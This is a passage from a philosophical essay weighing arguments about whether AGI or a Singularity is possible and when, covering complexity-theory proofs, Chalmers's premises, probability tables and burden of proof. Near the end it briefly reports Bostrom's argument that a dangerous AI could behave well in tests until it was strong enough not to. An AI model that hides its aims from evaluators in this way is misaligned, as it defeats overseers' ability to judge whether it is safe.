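Rapaport had already objected to an earlier version of the argument on these grounds. As he reconstructs it, Landgrebe and Smith list the difficult things a machine would have to do in conversation, list the known mathematical methods, show that none is good enough, and conclude that the job cannot be done. The conclusion follows only if there are no methods left to discover. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand the motion of the planets.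 Smith told Rapaport that hoping for new methods was like defending perpetual motion machines. Rapaport answered that physicists have independent arguments against perpetual motion, while he and Smith were still debating whether any such argument exists against AI. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) made the same complaint about the finished book, which in his view shows only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

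Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction. They expect tests with a constant supply of genuinely new material to show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training data. They also concede that AI systems have made measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep the questions out of the training data. This progress is some evidence against their prediction, although they can always reply that the new questions resembled the old ones too closely.

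### Whether learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the psychologist and computer scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept that cognition is a form of computation and that AGI is therefore possible in principle. They deny that anybody can build it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024).

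They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in every kind of situation, and who may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She needs a program A, no bigger than her computer's memory, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. For a situation s, let B(s) be the behaviours that a person might show and B all possible behaviours. The program must satisfy

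Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time and Dr. Ingenia has to do a little better than that. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she runs her method.

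The proof that she cannot do this efficiently relies on another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a set of questions paired with yes-or-no answers, with a guarantee that either a small, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on these pairs and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat the coin toss, the first case would hold, and if it kept failing, the second would. She would then have solved Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible, so she has no such method.

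"Intractable" here means that the resources required grow far faster than the complexity of the situation. If the time doubled with every extra bit of description, for example, going from 50 bits to 100 would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. (Strictly, the result is that the problem is NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient solution, but nobody has proved it.) Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call systems that seem to be "decoys".

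Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake. The proof starts with a distribution of human behaviour, but in the step that uses Hirahara's result, the same letter stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, and not that human behaviour is among the things no method can learn. Real behaviour has a great deal of structure; human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess.

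Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, illustrates the problem by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet". The mathematics does not change, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify this well-known collection of photographs, though machines learned to do so years ago. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

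One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes some unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small. People who follow a long procedure use pen and paper, and a machine that could learn from their notes would have an easier task. He also points out that real learning methods have built-in assumptions that suit some problems much better than others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had assumptions that suited natural images. Nobody knows whether equally suitable assumptions exist for general intelligence, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning it is feasible.

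The proof also doesn't cover the kind of machine that matters most to believers. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, but a machine can excel at a task without doing so. A chess program, for example, can beat everyone with moves no person would consider. Similarly, a machine could match or exceed human ability at research without behaving like a human researcher. Van Rooij and colleagues are right, however, that nobody is entitled to call AGI inevitable without a method that is certain to find it in a realistic time. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability.

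### What a proof of impossibility would look like

Rapaport holds that nobody has a logical or mathematical reason to think AI will fail. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm can produce it. Computability is a mathematical notion, so he thinks only a mathematical argument could show that cognition is not computable.

Rapaport's model is Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose a program H could tell, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop. We could then write a second program that runs H on itself, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H's prediction about this program is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians accept this proof without reservation. Rapaport observes that no argument against AI has won that kind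 of acceptance, while programs already do many things that once seemed to require a mind.

Rapaport also suggests that it may be impossible to prove that some cognition is uncomputable. "Cognition" is an informal notion, and nobody can formally prove that an informal notion does or does not coincide with a mathematical one. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to a proof that all cognition is computable. He goes too far when he infers that there is currently no reason to believe that cognition is uncomputable. People can have evidence for a claim without a proof, and persistent failure to reproduce some human ability on computers would be weak evidence that cognition is not fully computable. The more careful form of his conclusion, that nobody has shown AGI to be impossible, is safe. He admits that human ingenuity, time or money may run out before anyone builds it.

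### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

If AGI is possible in principle, something has to connect the possibility with an event. Chalmers supplies the connection by adding a time limit and an escape clause to each of his premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ (more intelligent than any human being) soon after, absent defeaters.
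3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. He defines "before long" as "within centuries", "soon after" as within decades, and "before too long" as the sum of the periods for the argument's three steps. If human-level AI took 250 years from 2010 and the other two steps took 40 years each, superintelligence would arrive in 2340. In that case, both Chalmers's premises and Boden's forecast for this century would be true.

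Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments mainly support the possibility of such an AI and do little to justify the time limit. He adds that our understanding of biological machines keeps improving and that he sees no limit to this. That is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't support any particular number of centuries. Birds showed people that flight was possible, but nobody could have worked out from watching them that powered flight would take until 1903.

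The second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers gives biological reproduction as an example of a method that isn't extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He expects that programming, machine learning or artificial evolution would be extendible, and that emulated brains would help find such a method. This seems the safest of the three premises, because almost every program people have written has turned out to be improvable.

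Chalmers uses Good's argument for the third premise, and whether the time limit holds depends on how long each generation of machines takes. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, gains of 10 percent a generation reach it in 49 generations. Superintelligence then arrives within decades, as Chalmers says, if each generation takes a year, but it takes almost five centuries if each generation takes ten years. He expects the generations to be short because the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. He thinks the most crucial assumption in this part of the argument is that the gains do not shrink.

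"Absent defeaters" sets aside only the futures in which people or machines could create more intelligent systems but don't. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a Singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. So the phrase does not cover a future in which people try for a thousand years and never find out how. The premise that they will acquire the capacity within centuries has to rule out that future.

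A forecast must also include the defeaters that the argument sets aside. For example, if the conclusion were 80 percent likely absent defeaters, and there were a 60 percent chance of no defeater, the chance of superintelligence from this route would be 48 percent. Chalmers gives no figure for defeaters, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will not want to go on. He also thinks human-level AI is more likely than not before 2100, and he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Neither estimate follows from the argument's three premises.

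### The first-step fallacy

People often use AI's early successes to argue from the possibility of human-level AI to a date for its arrival. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this was usually a mistake, which Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to infer from a program's impressive results that its makers are partway to human-level AI and need only continue, when the same approach may not lead there. Rapaport quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened such hopes to the belief that "someone climbing a tree is making progress toward reaching the moon".

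The climber can't reach the moon because the tree has a top, and nothing he learns about branches helps him build a rocket. If distance were the only problem, Kurzweil could answer that doubling his height every year would take the climber from 30 metres to the moon in 24 years. An exponential trend in an ability that a program already has therefore doesn't answer Dreyfus. Believers have to show that the same methods, or methods that grow out of them, lead to the missing abilities.

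Rapaport accepts this burden, and he mentions an idea that could make it easier to meet. The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro thought that most aspects of cognition are "AI-complete", meaning that fully solving any one of them would require or produce a solution to all the others. Really understanding a conversation, for instance, may take common sense, memory, planning and knowledge of other people. If Shapiro was right, complete success at language would be most of the work, not just a first step. But a program that manages part of one ability might still be no closer to the rest, and it is hard to tell partial success from complete success until the failures appear.

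The fallacy also doesn't show that the next step will fail. According to Rapaport, Hubert Dreyfus himself claimed in 1965 that computers would not be able to play chess well. His deeper objection was that people rely on unconscious know-how that nobody can write down as explicit rules. That gave him good reason to doubt the rule-following programs of his day, and he may have been right about them. But his objection did not rule out other approaches. After rule-following programs reached their limit, neural networks went further by learning a good deal of this know-how from examples.

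Chalmers mostly avoids the fallacy because he argues from brains and evolution instead of from the latest program, but this also leaves his argument vague about timing. He says that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult and that the long series of disappointed pioneers should temper our optimism.

### Yearly chances

A simple calculation shows how much is missing between "possible" and a date. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h stays the same, the chance that the event happens within N years is

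1 − (1 − h)ᴺ

There are 74 years from 2027 to 2100, counting both. If AGI has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52 percent. The table compares this with the results of some other assumptions, none of which is an estimate.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance by 2100 | Chance of ever |
|---|---|---|
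| 0.1%, constant | 7% | 100% |
| 1%, constant | 52% | 100% |
| 3%, constant | 90% | 100% |
| 1% in 2027, then shrinking by 2% of itself each year | 32% | 39% |
| 0.1% in 2027, then growing by 5% of itself each year | 52% | 100% |

AGI is possible in principle in every row, so we cannot use its possibility to determine which row describes our world. In the first row, AGI is bound to arrive eventually, but there is a 93 percent chance that it won't arrive this century, and its arrival doesn't become more likely than not until around 2719. A believer who says "never is a long time" and a skeptic who says "not by 2100" could both cite this row.

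The believer's reply fails in the fourth row, because a long time helps only if the yearly chances don't shrink too fast. AGI remains possible every year forever, yet the chance that it ever arrives is only about 39 percent, because the yearly chances from 2027 onward add up to only one-half. Most of that 39 percent falls before 2100, and all later years together contribute about seven percentage points.

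The yearly chances of AGI need not stay constant. For AGI to be certain eventually, they only have to add up to infinity. Suppose that the chance is 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third, and so on. These chances shrink slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so AGI is certain to arrive. But the chance by 2100 is only about 5 percent, and it would take nearly 10³⁰ years to reach 50 percent. A believer could truthfully call AGI inevitable in this case, even though for all practical purposes it would never arrive.

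Whether the yearly chance of AGI will fall or rise is an empirical question. It would fall if researchers had already tried the most promising ideas, or if funders lost patience, as Boden expected. It would rise if each generation of AI systems made the next one easier to build. In the last row of the table, a yearly chance that starts at one in a thousand and rises to about 3.5 percent by 2100 gives the same 52 percent by that date as a constant 1 percent. This is a more useful way to put the believers' argument from accelerating progress, because it makes clear that the progress has to raise the chance of AGI, not just the speed of computers.

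Nick Bostrom stated similar conditions in 2009, according to Fisher and Severini. He thought technology would carry us beyond the human condition if present trends continued indefinitely and superintelligence proved feasible. He considered both likely but did not think anyone could guarantee either in advance. Refuting Searle, Lucas or Landgrebe and Smith helps only with the condition that superintelligence is feasible.

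AGI will also arrive eventually only if people keep trying to build it. Suppose that each year brings a 1 percent chance of AGI and a separate 0.5 percent chance of something that ends AI research for good, such as a catastrophic war or a permanent, enforced ban. Success is then twice as likely as a permanent stop in any given year, so the chance that AGI ever arrives is two-thirds instead of 100 percent, and the chance by 2100 falls from 52 to 45 percent. A believer who says "eventually" without Chalmers's qualification has to argue that this second risk is negligible, or that it will fall faster than the chance of success does.

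## Who must prove what, for "never" and for "by the end of the century"

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible or that it must arrive by 2100. Each camp tends to treat the other's lack of proof as support for its own view. Believers ask skeptics to explain why machines will never surpass us, and skeptics answer that believers made the claim and should defend it. They are arguing about who has the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons for a claim before others need to accept it.

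### What the rule does and does not settle

In a debate, whoever asserts something has to support it. Bertrand Russell illustrated the rule with a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could disprove the teapot, but Russell thought that was no reason to believe in it.

The burden-of-proof rule determines who has to argue next, not how probable a claim is. If someone tosses a coin and covers it, the claim that it landed heads is unproved but has an even chance of being true. Russell's teapot is also unproved, but it is improbable because teapots don't get into orbit unless somebody launches them, and we would probably have heard about the launch. So a believer's failure to prove that the Singularity is coming doesn't make it improbable, and a skeptic who calls it improbable needs evidence for that claim.

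It is a mistake to call a claim true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. This is the argument from ignorance, a name that goes back to John Locke. But missing evidence does count when we would expect to have found it by now. A thorough search of a house can rule out an elephant but not a needle. Similarly, seventy years without AGI count heavily against Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and hardly at all against Chalmers, who allows centuries.

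In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson criticised one version of this argument, which he called the "argument from absence of counterarguments": nobody can name the obstacle that would stop the Singularity, so nothing will stop it. He thought this reasoning gets weaker the further ahead we look, and asked whether anyone could name a pre-1950 prediction about the twenty-first century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint. He applied the same standard to his own field and never took it for granted that quantum computers were possible. His point is good, but it also counts against a skeptic who argues that nobody can name a method that would work, since methods can turn up as unexpectedly as obstacles.

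Skeptics also take on a burden of proof when they move from "I am not convinced" to "it cannot happen". Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L*, described his "AItheists" as people who believe that computers "cannot do x". Someone who withholds judgement has nothing to prove, but people who must decide what to study, fund or regulate can't withhold it for long, because doing nothing is also a decision.

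### What would settle each claim

The four forecasts differ in what could prove them right or wrong, and in when that could happen.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eventually" | A Singularity at any date | Only a proof of impossibility, or the end of everyone who could build one | Events could confirm it on any day; waiting can never refute it |
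| "By 2100" | A Singularity before the end of 2100 | The end of 2100 without one | Confirmed on any day until then, or refuted on 31 December 2100 |
| "Not by 2100" | The end of 2100 without one | A Singularity before then | Refuted on any day until then, or confirmed on 31 December 2100 |
| "Never" | Only a proof of impossibility, or the end of everyone who could build one | A Singularity at any date | Events could refute it on any day; waiting can never confirm it |

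No amount of waiting can disprove the claim that a Singularity will happen eventually, or prove the claim that it never will. That makes "eventually" a safer prediction than "never", but it has no bearing on which is true. A believer who says "by 2100" takes a real risk, because the claim can fail on a date known in advance. He deserves some credit for that, but loses it if he retreats to "eventually" as the date approaches.

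The probability of AGI by 2100 can also fall before the deadline because fewer years remain, even if nobody learns anything new about AI. With the constant yearly chance of 1 percent used earlier, AGI was 52 percent likely by 2100. If it has not arrived by the end of 2060, that probability falls to 33 percent, and if it has not arrived by the end of 2090, to 10 percent. The chance that it arrives eventually stays at 100 percent throughout.

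The table relies on people recognising a Singularity when they see one, and they might not. Sam Altman has already announced one, in a sense that most believers would not accept. People who bet on whether one will happen by 2100 should therefore agree beforehand on what counts, for example a machine that designs a better successor without human help, followed by several more generations that do the same.

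Boden's own forecast has a similar problem. She did not expect a Singularity in "the foreseeable future", which has no end date. If she meant the twenty years after her book came out in 2016, her forecast would fail if a Singularity came before 2036 and hold if none did. If the phrase means "the next twenty years" whenever a skeptic repeats it, the deadline moves forward every year and the forecast can never be proved right. Skeptics can fairly ask believers for dates, but they should also give their own.

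### "Never is a long time"

When a believer answers that "never" is a long time, a skeptic may have reason to raise her estimate that the Singularity will ever happen, but not her estimate for this century. Suppose she gives it a 10 percent chance by 2100 and a 40 percent chance of ever happening. The answer persuades her that she has been too dismissive about the distant future, and she raises the second figure to 80 percent. The extra 40 points all belong to dates after 2100, because the believer's only argument is the length of the future, so her forecast for this century stays at 10 percent.

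Suppose next that a believer gives the Singularity a 60 percent chance of happening by 2100 and a 90 percent chance of happening eventually. He admits that Kurzweil's curves don't prove the date, and he lowers the first figure to 20 percent. The missing proof is no reason to move the other 40 points to "never". If he still expects people to keep trying, he will move them to the years after 2100.

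A skeptic who says only "not by 2100" can therefore concede the point, as Boden does, and give up almost nothing. She even allows that skeptics may come to accept that the Singularity will happen after a very long delay, and she calls their position a hypothesis or a bet. "Bet" is the better word, because a person can bet sensibly without a conclusive argument. The concession fits less well with her remark that AI "probably won't" equal human intelligence in practice. Without a date, that remark is a mild form of "never", and the length of the future does count against it.

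Many disagreements between the camps are about how likely something is, and the burden of proof does little to settle those. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) goes through the six arguments in Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Yampolskiy reads Walsh as saying that a Singularity is possible but unlikely, and he reaches similar conclusions, except that he gives more weight to "likely to happen". Both titles contain the word "may", so both can be true. To settle their remaining disagreement, Walsh and Yampolskiy would have to give probabilities and defend them.

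### Whether belief in the Singularity is faith

Other critics say that believers have not met their burden of proof at all. Bringsjord and Bringsjord make this charge in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, which they wrote up first as a short abstract and then, in 2012, as a chapter with Paul Bello. They use a framework from the philosophy of religion for claims that are "weighty and unseen", meaning that they concern something of great importance that nobody can yet observe. They put the claim that the Singularity will come within about a century in the same class as the traditional examples, miracles and the existence of God.

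They recognise three views about when a person ought to believe such a claim. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, and empiricists require direct perception of the thing in question. Fideists believe without evidence, or even because the evidence is against the belief. Each view has stronger and weaker forms. A strong rationalist, for instance, requires a proof, while a moderate one accepts an argument that is merely "evident".

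Bringsjord and Bringsjord then argue by elimination. They reject the abstract arguments for the Singularity, including Chalmers's, as unsound or uncertain. Nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, and they count what people had seen so far as evidence against one, since a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine at the time. The remaining basis for belief is fideism, which relies on faith rather than reason. They find it tolerable in religion, though Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought little of it even there, but unacceptable in science and engineering.

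The chapter attacks Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, by raising a possibility. Human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, as an imaginary machine that could complete infinitely many steps would be. If so, AI that runs on ordinary computers can never match us. This involves no contradiction, so the chapter is right that the premise is not certain. But it is also possible that tomorrow's weather will break every record, and that doesn't make weather forecasting a matter of faith. Showing that the premise is doubtful as well as uncertain would require some evidence that human minds have this power.

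Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Scientists do better by adding observation and experiment, but nobody can run an experiment on the future of technology. He recommended drawing up several scenarios, as planners do, deciding what signs would point to each, and watching for them. He conceded that some of the people involved may be acting on faith and thought this was fine, because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less.

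Vinge points out that the framework leaves out forecasts based on evidence. Geologists expect a major earthquake in California within the next hundred years because of the record of past earthquakes and what they know about faults. Their forecast may be good or bad, but it isn't an act of faith. Yet the framework's strict standards would make them fideists, because the event is weighty and unseen, and nobody can prove deductively that it will happen or perceive it in advance. The framework could accommodate their forecast by relaxing rationalism to accept probable arguments. A careful forecast about AI would then qualify too, and the question would again be how good the evidence is.

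The toddler example is weak evidence because it describes only the machines of around 2011, and Kurzweil's lily pond shows why a machine's shortcomings in one year are a poor guide to the next ninety. The charge of faith does fit believers who say that the Singularity is inevitable and can't be persuaded to give up a predicted date. The paper that makes the charge does not claim to have shown that the Singularity won't happen, and says explicitly that it may, whatever the quality of the reasons for expecting it.

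### How good the evidence has to be

A milder demand is that a claim this strange needs unusually good evidence. Thorstad relies on that principle. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tries to work out how good the evidence would have to be. The essay is about AI that can do essentially all the work people now do to advance science and technology. Such AI wouldn't be a Singularity by itself, but it would be able to start Good's loop.

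Karnofsky puts the chance of this kind of AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it comes, he sees at least an even chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whoever or whatever takes over will be able to found a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Multiplying the 2100 estimate by the two even chances gives 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in six. Overall, he estimates a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century there will ever be, in one sense or another.

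His own first reaction was "that's too wild," and he considers it a reasonable one. He thinks people who react this way usually have a comparison in mind that makes the claim look unlikely before they examine the arguments. When a founder says her company will be the next Google, we think of the enormous number of startups that weren't. That comparison gives us a starting probability, or prior, and the burden of proof is the gap between it and the probability she claims.

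The obvious way to estimate the chance that a given century is the most important is to compare it with all the others. People have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important.

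Karnofsky replies that our century is not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another eighty centuries or so. If there is a 10 percent chance that a galactic civilisation will begin within the next 100 centuries, then the chance that it begins in any given one of them averages about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own figure, so he has a burden of proof to meet.

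We can measure this burden of proof using odds. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to one in six means raising the odds from 1:999 to 1:5, so the evidence must be about 200 times more probable if Karnofsky's claim is true than if it is false. Eight independent findings, each twice as probable if the claim is true, would be enough, since 2⁸ is 256. A positive medical test is evidence of about this strength if the test detects 90 percent of cases and gives a false alarm in slightly under half a percent of healthy people. This standard is demanding but achievable. If the starting probability is 1 in 100,000, however, the factor is 20,000, and trends and analogies are unlikely to provide evidence that strong. The burden therefore depends mostly on which comparison we start from, and Karnofsky can't prove that his is the right one.

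Economic growth offers a different starting point. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI that automated research might raise that to 100 percent a year or more. If such a change were close, we might expect growth to be speeding up already, and in the richest countries it isn't. Karnofsky considers this a good reason to doubt forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over the whole of history, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection based on that record reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The projection came with a warning to take the dates loosely, because the model doesn't allow for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution, so it reduces the believers' burden of proof only a little.

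Karnofsky also objects that such starting points are too general. Somebody presumably does live in the most important century, he argues, and we should be suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. But a rule that is wrong in one century out of 100,000 is extremely accurate. Its only mistake comes at the worst possible time, which is a reason to prepare for the possibility that this is the most important century, but not to think it likely.

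### Forecasting from the record of failure

Karnofsky takes one of his starting points from Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors". Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation when AI research begins. Once a year she hears how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't yet succeeded. She knows nothing else about AI. According to Karnofsky, Davidson concluded that in 2021 she should have given AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. Davidson's range for 2100 was 5 to 35 percent.

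The method extends an old puzzle about how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has always risen before. Laplace's rule of succession, which served earlier for Kurzweil's changes of hardware, is the classic answer. After n years without success, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

By convention, AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2026, researchers will have gone 70 years without AGI, with 74 years left until the end of 2100. The chance of AGI by then is 74/145, or about 51 percent.

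This figure is surprisingly high for a record of nothing but failure because Laplace's rule treats every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely before anyone has tried. It therefore implies that the scientists at Dartmouth had an even chance of reaching AGI in the first year, by 1957. If the first year's chance was instead 1 in 300, the formula becomes m / (n + m + 299), and the chance by 2100 falls to 74/443, or 17 percent. First-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 give results from 6 to 30 percent, close to Davidson's range.

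The starting year matters too, but how much depends on the same assumption.

| When the effort began | Years without success | AGI by 2100, Laplace's rule | AGI by 2100, first-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 83% | 19% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 51% | 17% |
| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on Babbage's engine | 183 | 29% | 13% |
| 10,000 years ago, with the first civilisations | 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

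With Laplace's rule, a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the start date. With the lower first-year chance, the choice among the three modern dates makes little difference, because someone who expected the work to be hard learns little from a few more decades of failure. Only the last row gives a completely different result, and it counts a year of Neolithic farming as an attempt at AGI equal to a year of modern research.

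Karnofsky notes that Davidson avoids this by also measuring effort in researchers' time and computing power, so that even with a start 10,000 years ago, most of the effort is recent or still to come. This is more sensible than counting years, but it can also give extreme results. If effort doubles every ten years, each coming decade will contain as much effort as all of history before it. Laplace's rule, applied to small units of effort, would then give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in each decade if it hadn't already, and a more than 99 percent chance of arriving by 2100, which is far more certainty than a forecaster who knows nothing about AI should have.

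Both formulas rule out "never", because they approach 100 percent as m grows. If somebody in 1956 had instead given "never" a 50 percent chance, and otherwise put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure would have raised "never" only to 55 percent. That person would now put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 7 percent. Each year without AGI slightly strengthens the skeptic's case for "never", but no number of years can make it certain.

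These figures are also for AGI, and a Singularity requires more than AGI. If AGI has an even chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, Davidson's 20 percent chance of AGI becomes a 10 percent chance of a Singularity.

### Ranges in place of burdens

Instead of asking who has to prove what, we could ask which probabilities a reasonable person might hold. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's prediction into three events:

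- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- C: the result transforms the world beyond recognition.

Since B requires A and C requires B, the probability of the Singularity is

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argues for a range of probabilities at each step rather than a single value. He thinks a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500, and multiplying the highest gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or just over 70 percent. He regards both results as extreme. For a moderate person, his ranges are 0.2 to 0.8 for each of the first two steps and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third, which give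 roughly 1 to 50 percent.

Nielsen sets these limits because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 percent certain of the spelling of a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Nobody understands well how the brain works or what AI requires, so he would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who gave human-level AI a 1 percent chance in the next hundred years. He would have the same trouble with 99 percent, because there may be unknown bottlenecks and there is at least a few percent chance that civilisation suffers a major setback in the meantime.

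Nielsen moves the burden of proof to anyone who is very confident, believer or skeptic. This seems fairer than placing it on whoever spoke first, and it suits this question better, since a confident "never" and a confident "by 2045" both require knowledge that nobody has.

His numbers are less secure than the principle. Ignorance alone can't justify a floor of 10 percent, because we would be just as ignorant about the next twelve months, and nobody would defend 10 percent for that. The floor depends on the hundred-year limit and some sense of how fast the field moves, which is the evidence the two camps were already disputing. The result also depends on how many steps the forecaster writes down. With six steps, each given a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the range would run from one in a million to 53 percent. A skeptic could push the lower limit down as far as she liked by dividing the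 story into more steps.

Even so, the ranges help compare people who appear to be on opposite sides. Karnofsky gives a two-thirds chance of AI that can automate research and, if that happens, an even chance that human beings lose their place as the main force in events. Together these come to one-third, which is inside Nielsen's moderate range. Physics World reported that Boden placed herself at the skeptical end of a spectrum on the chances of superhuman AI, without giving a number. An estimate of 3 percent for this century would put her in the moderate range too.

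### Believing and taking precautions

People need less evidence to take a precaution than to hold a belief. A homeowner who buys fire insurance doesn't believe her house will burn down. Her purchase can be sensible even if she thinks the chance of a fire is one in 500, which is Nielsen's lower limit for the chance of the Singularity. Boden reports that both believers and skeptics reason this way about AI, and support precautions against a disastrous Singularity even if its probability is very small.

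The comparison she has to make is simple. Let p be the probability of the disaster, r the fraction of that risk that a precaution removes, L the loss and c the cost. The precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > c

Suppose the loss is a million units and a precaution removes a tenth of the risk. If the precaution costs 10 units, it is worth taking when p, the probability of the loss, is above 1 in 10,000. If it costs 10,000 units, p has to be above 1 in 10. A small probability may therefore justify paying for safety research without justifying a ban on AI development, so the burden of proof depends on which precaution is proposed. A skeptic can consistently support the research and oppose the ban.

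Some philosophers think even small precautions aren't worthwhile, because attention is limited. *AGI skepticism*, an article on LessWrong, reports that Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts people from more immediate threats. Alfred Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on unlikely scenarios. They are right that c has to include whatever else the same people could have done. But even then, a small probability of a large enough loss can outweigh c. Members of an expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were generally skeptical about an intelligence explosion but did not dismiss the issue.

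The formula gives bad advice if nothing constrains p. For a large enough L, it justifies paying for protection against any imaginable disaster, even one with no evidence behind it. *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* describes a related difficulty in Nick Bostrom's defense of AI risk. Skeptical theists hold that if we see no good reason for some terrible suffering, we can't infer that God has none, because his reasons may be beyond us. Bostrom argued that good behavior in tests wouldn't show that a machine was safe, since a clever machine with dangerous aims would also behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. If no observation could reassure us, our estimate of the danger could only go up. The article leaves open whether this discredits the warning or is one more reason to heed it, and calls for clearer standards about when "it could happen" is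 enough.

Anyone who wants others to take precautions against a Singularity has to show more than that it is possible in principle. They have to offer at least a rough probability and some reason to think the precautions would work. Both are easier to provide for measures that would also prevent smaller accidents, and Boden gives an example that has nothing to do with superintelligence. In October 1960, an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. The people on duty doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet delegation at the United Nations had not been behaving as if their country was about to start a war, and overrode the machine. Keeping people in a position to do that was worthwhile in 1960 without any consideration of how likely a Singularity was.

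## How past predictions and expert surveys have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI for more than seventy years, and others have said for almost as long that it can't be done. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and machines have done several of the things that doubters ruled out.

### Forecasts that named a date

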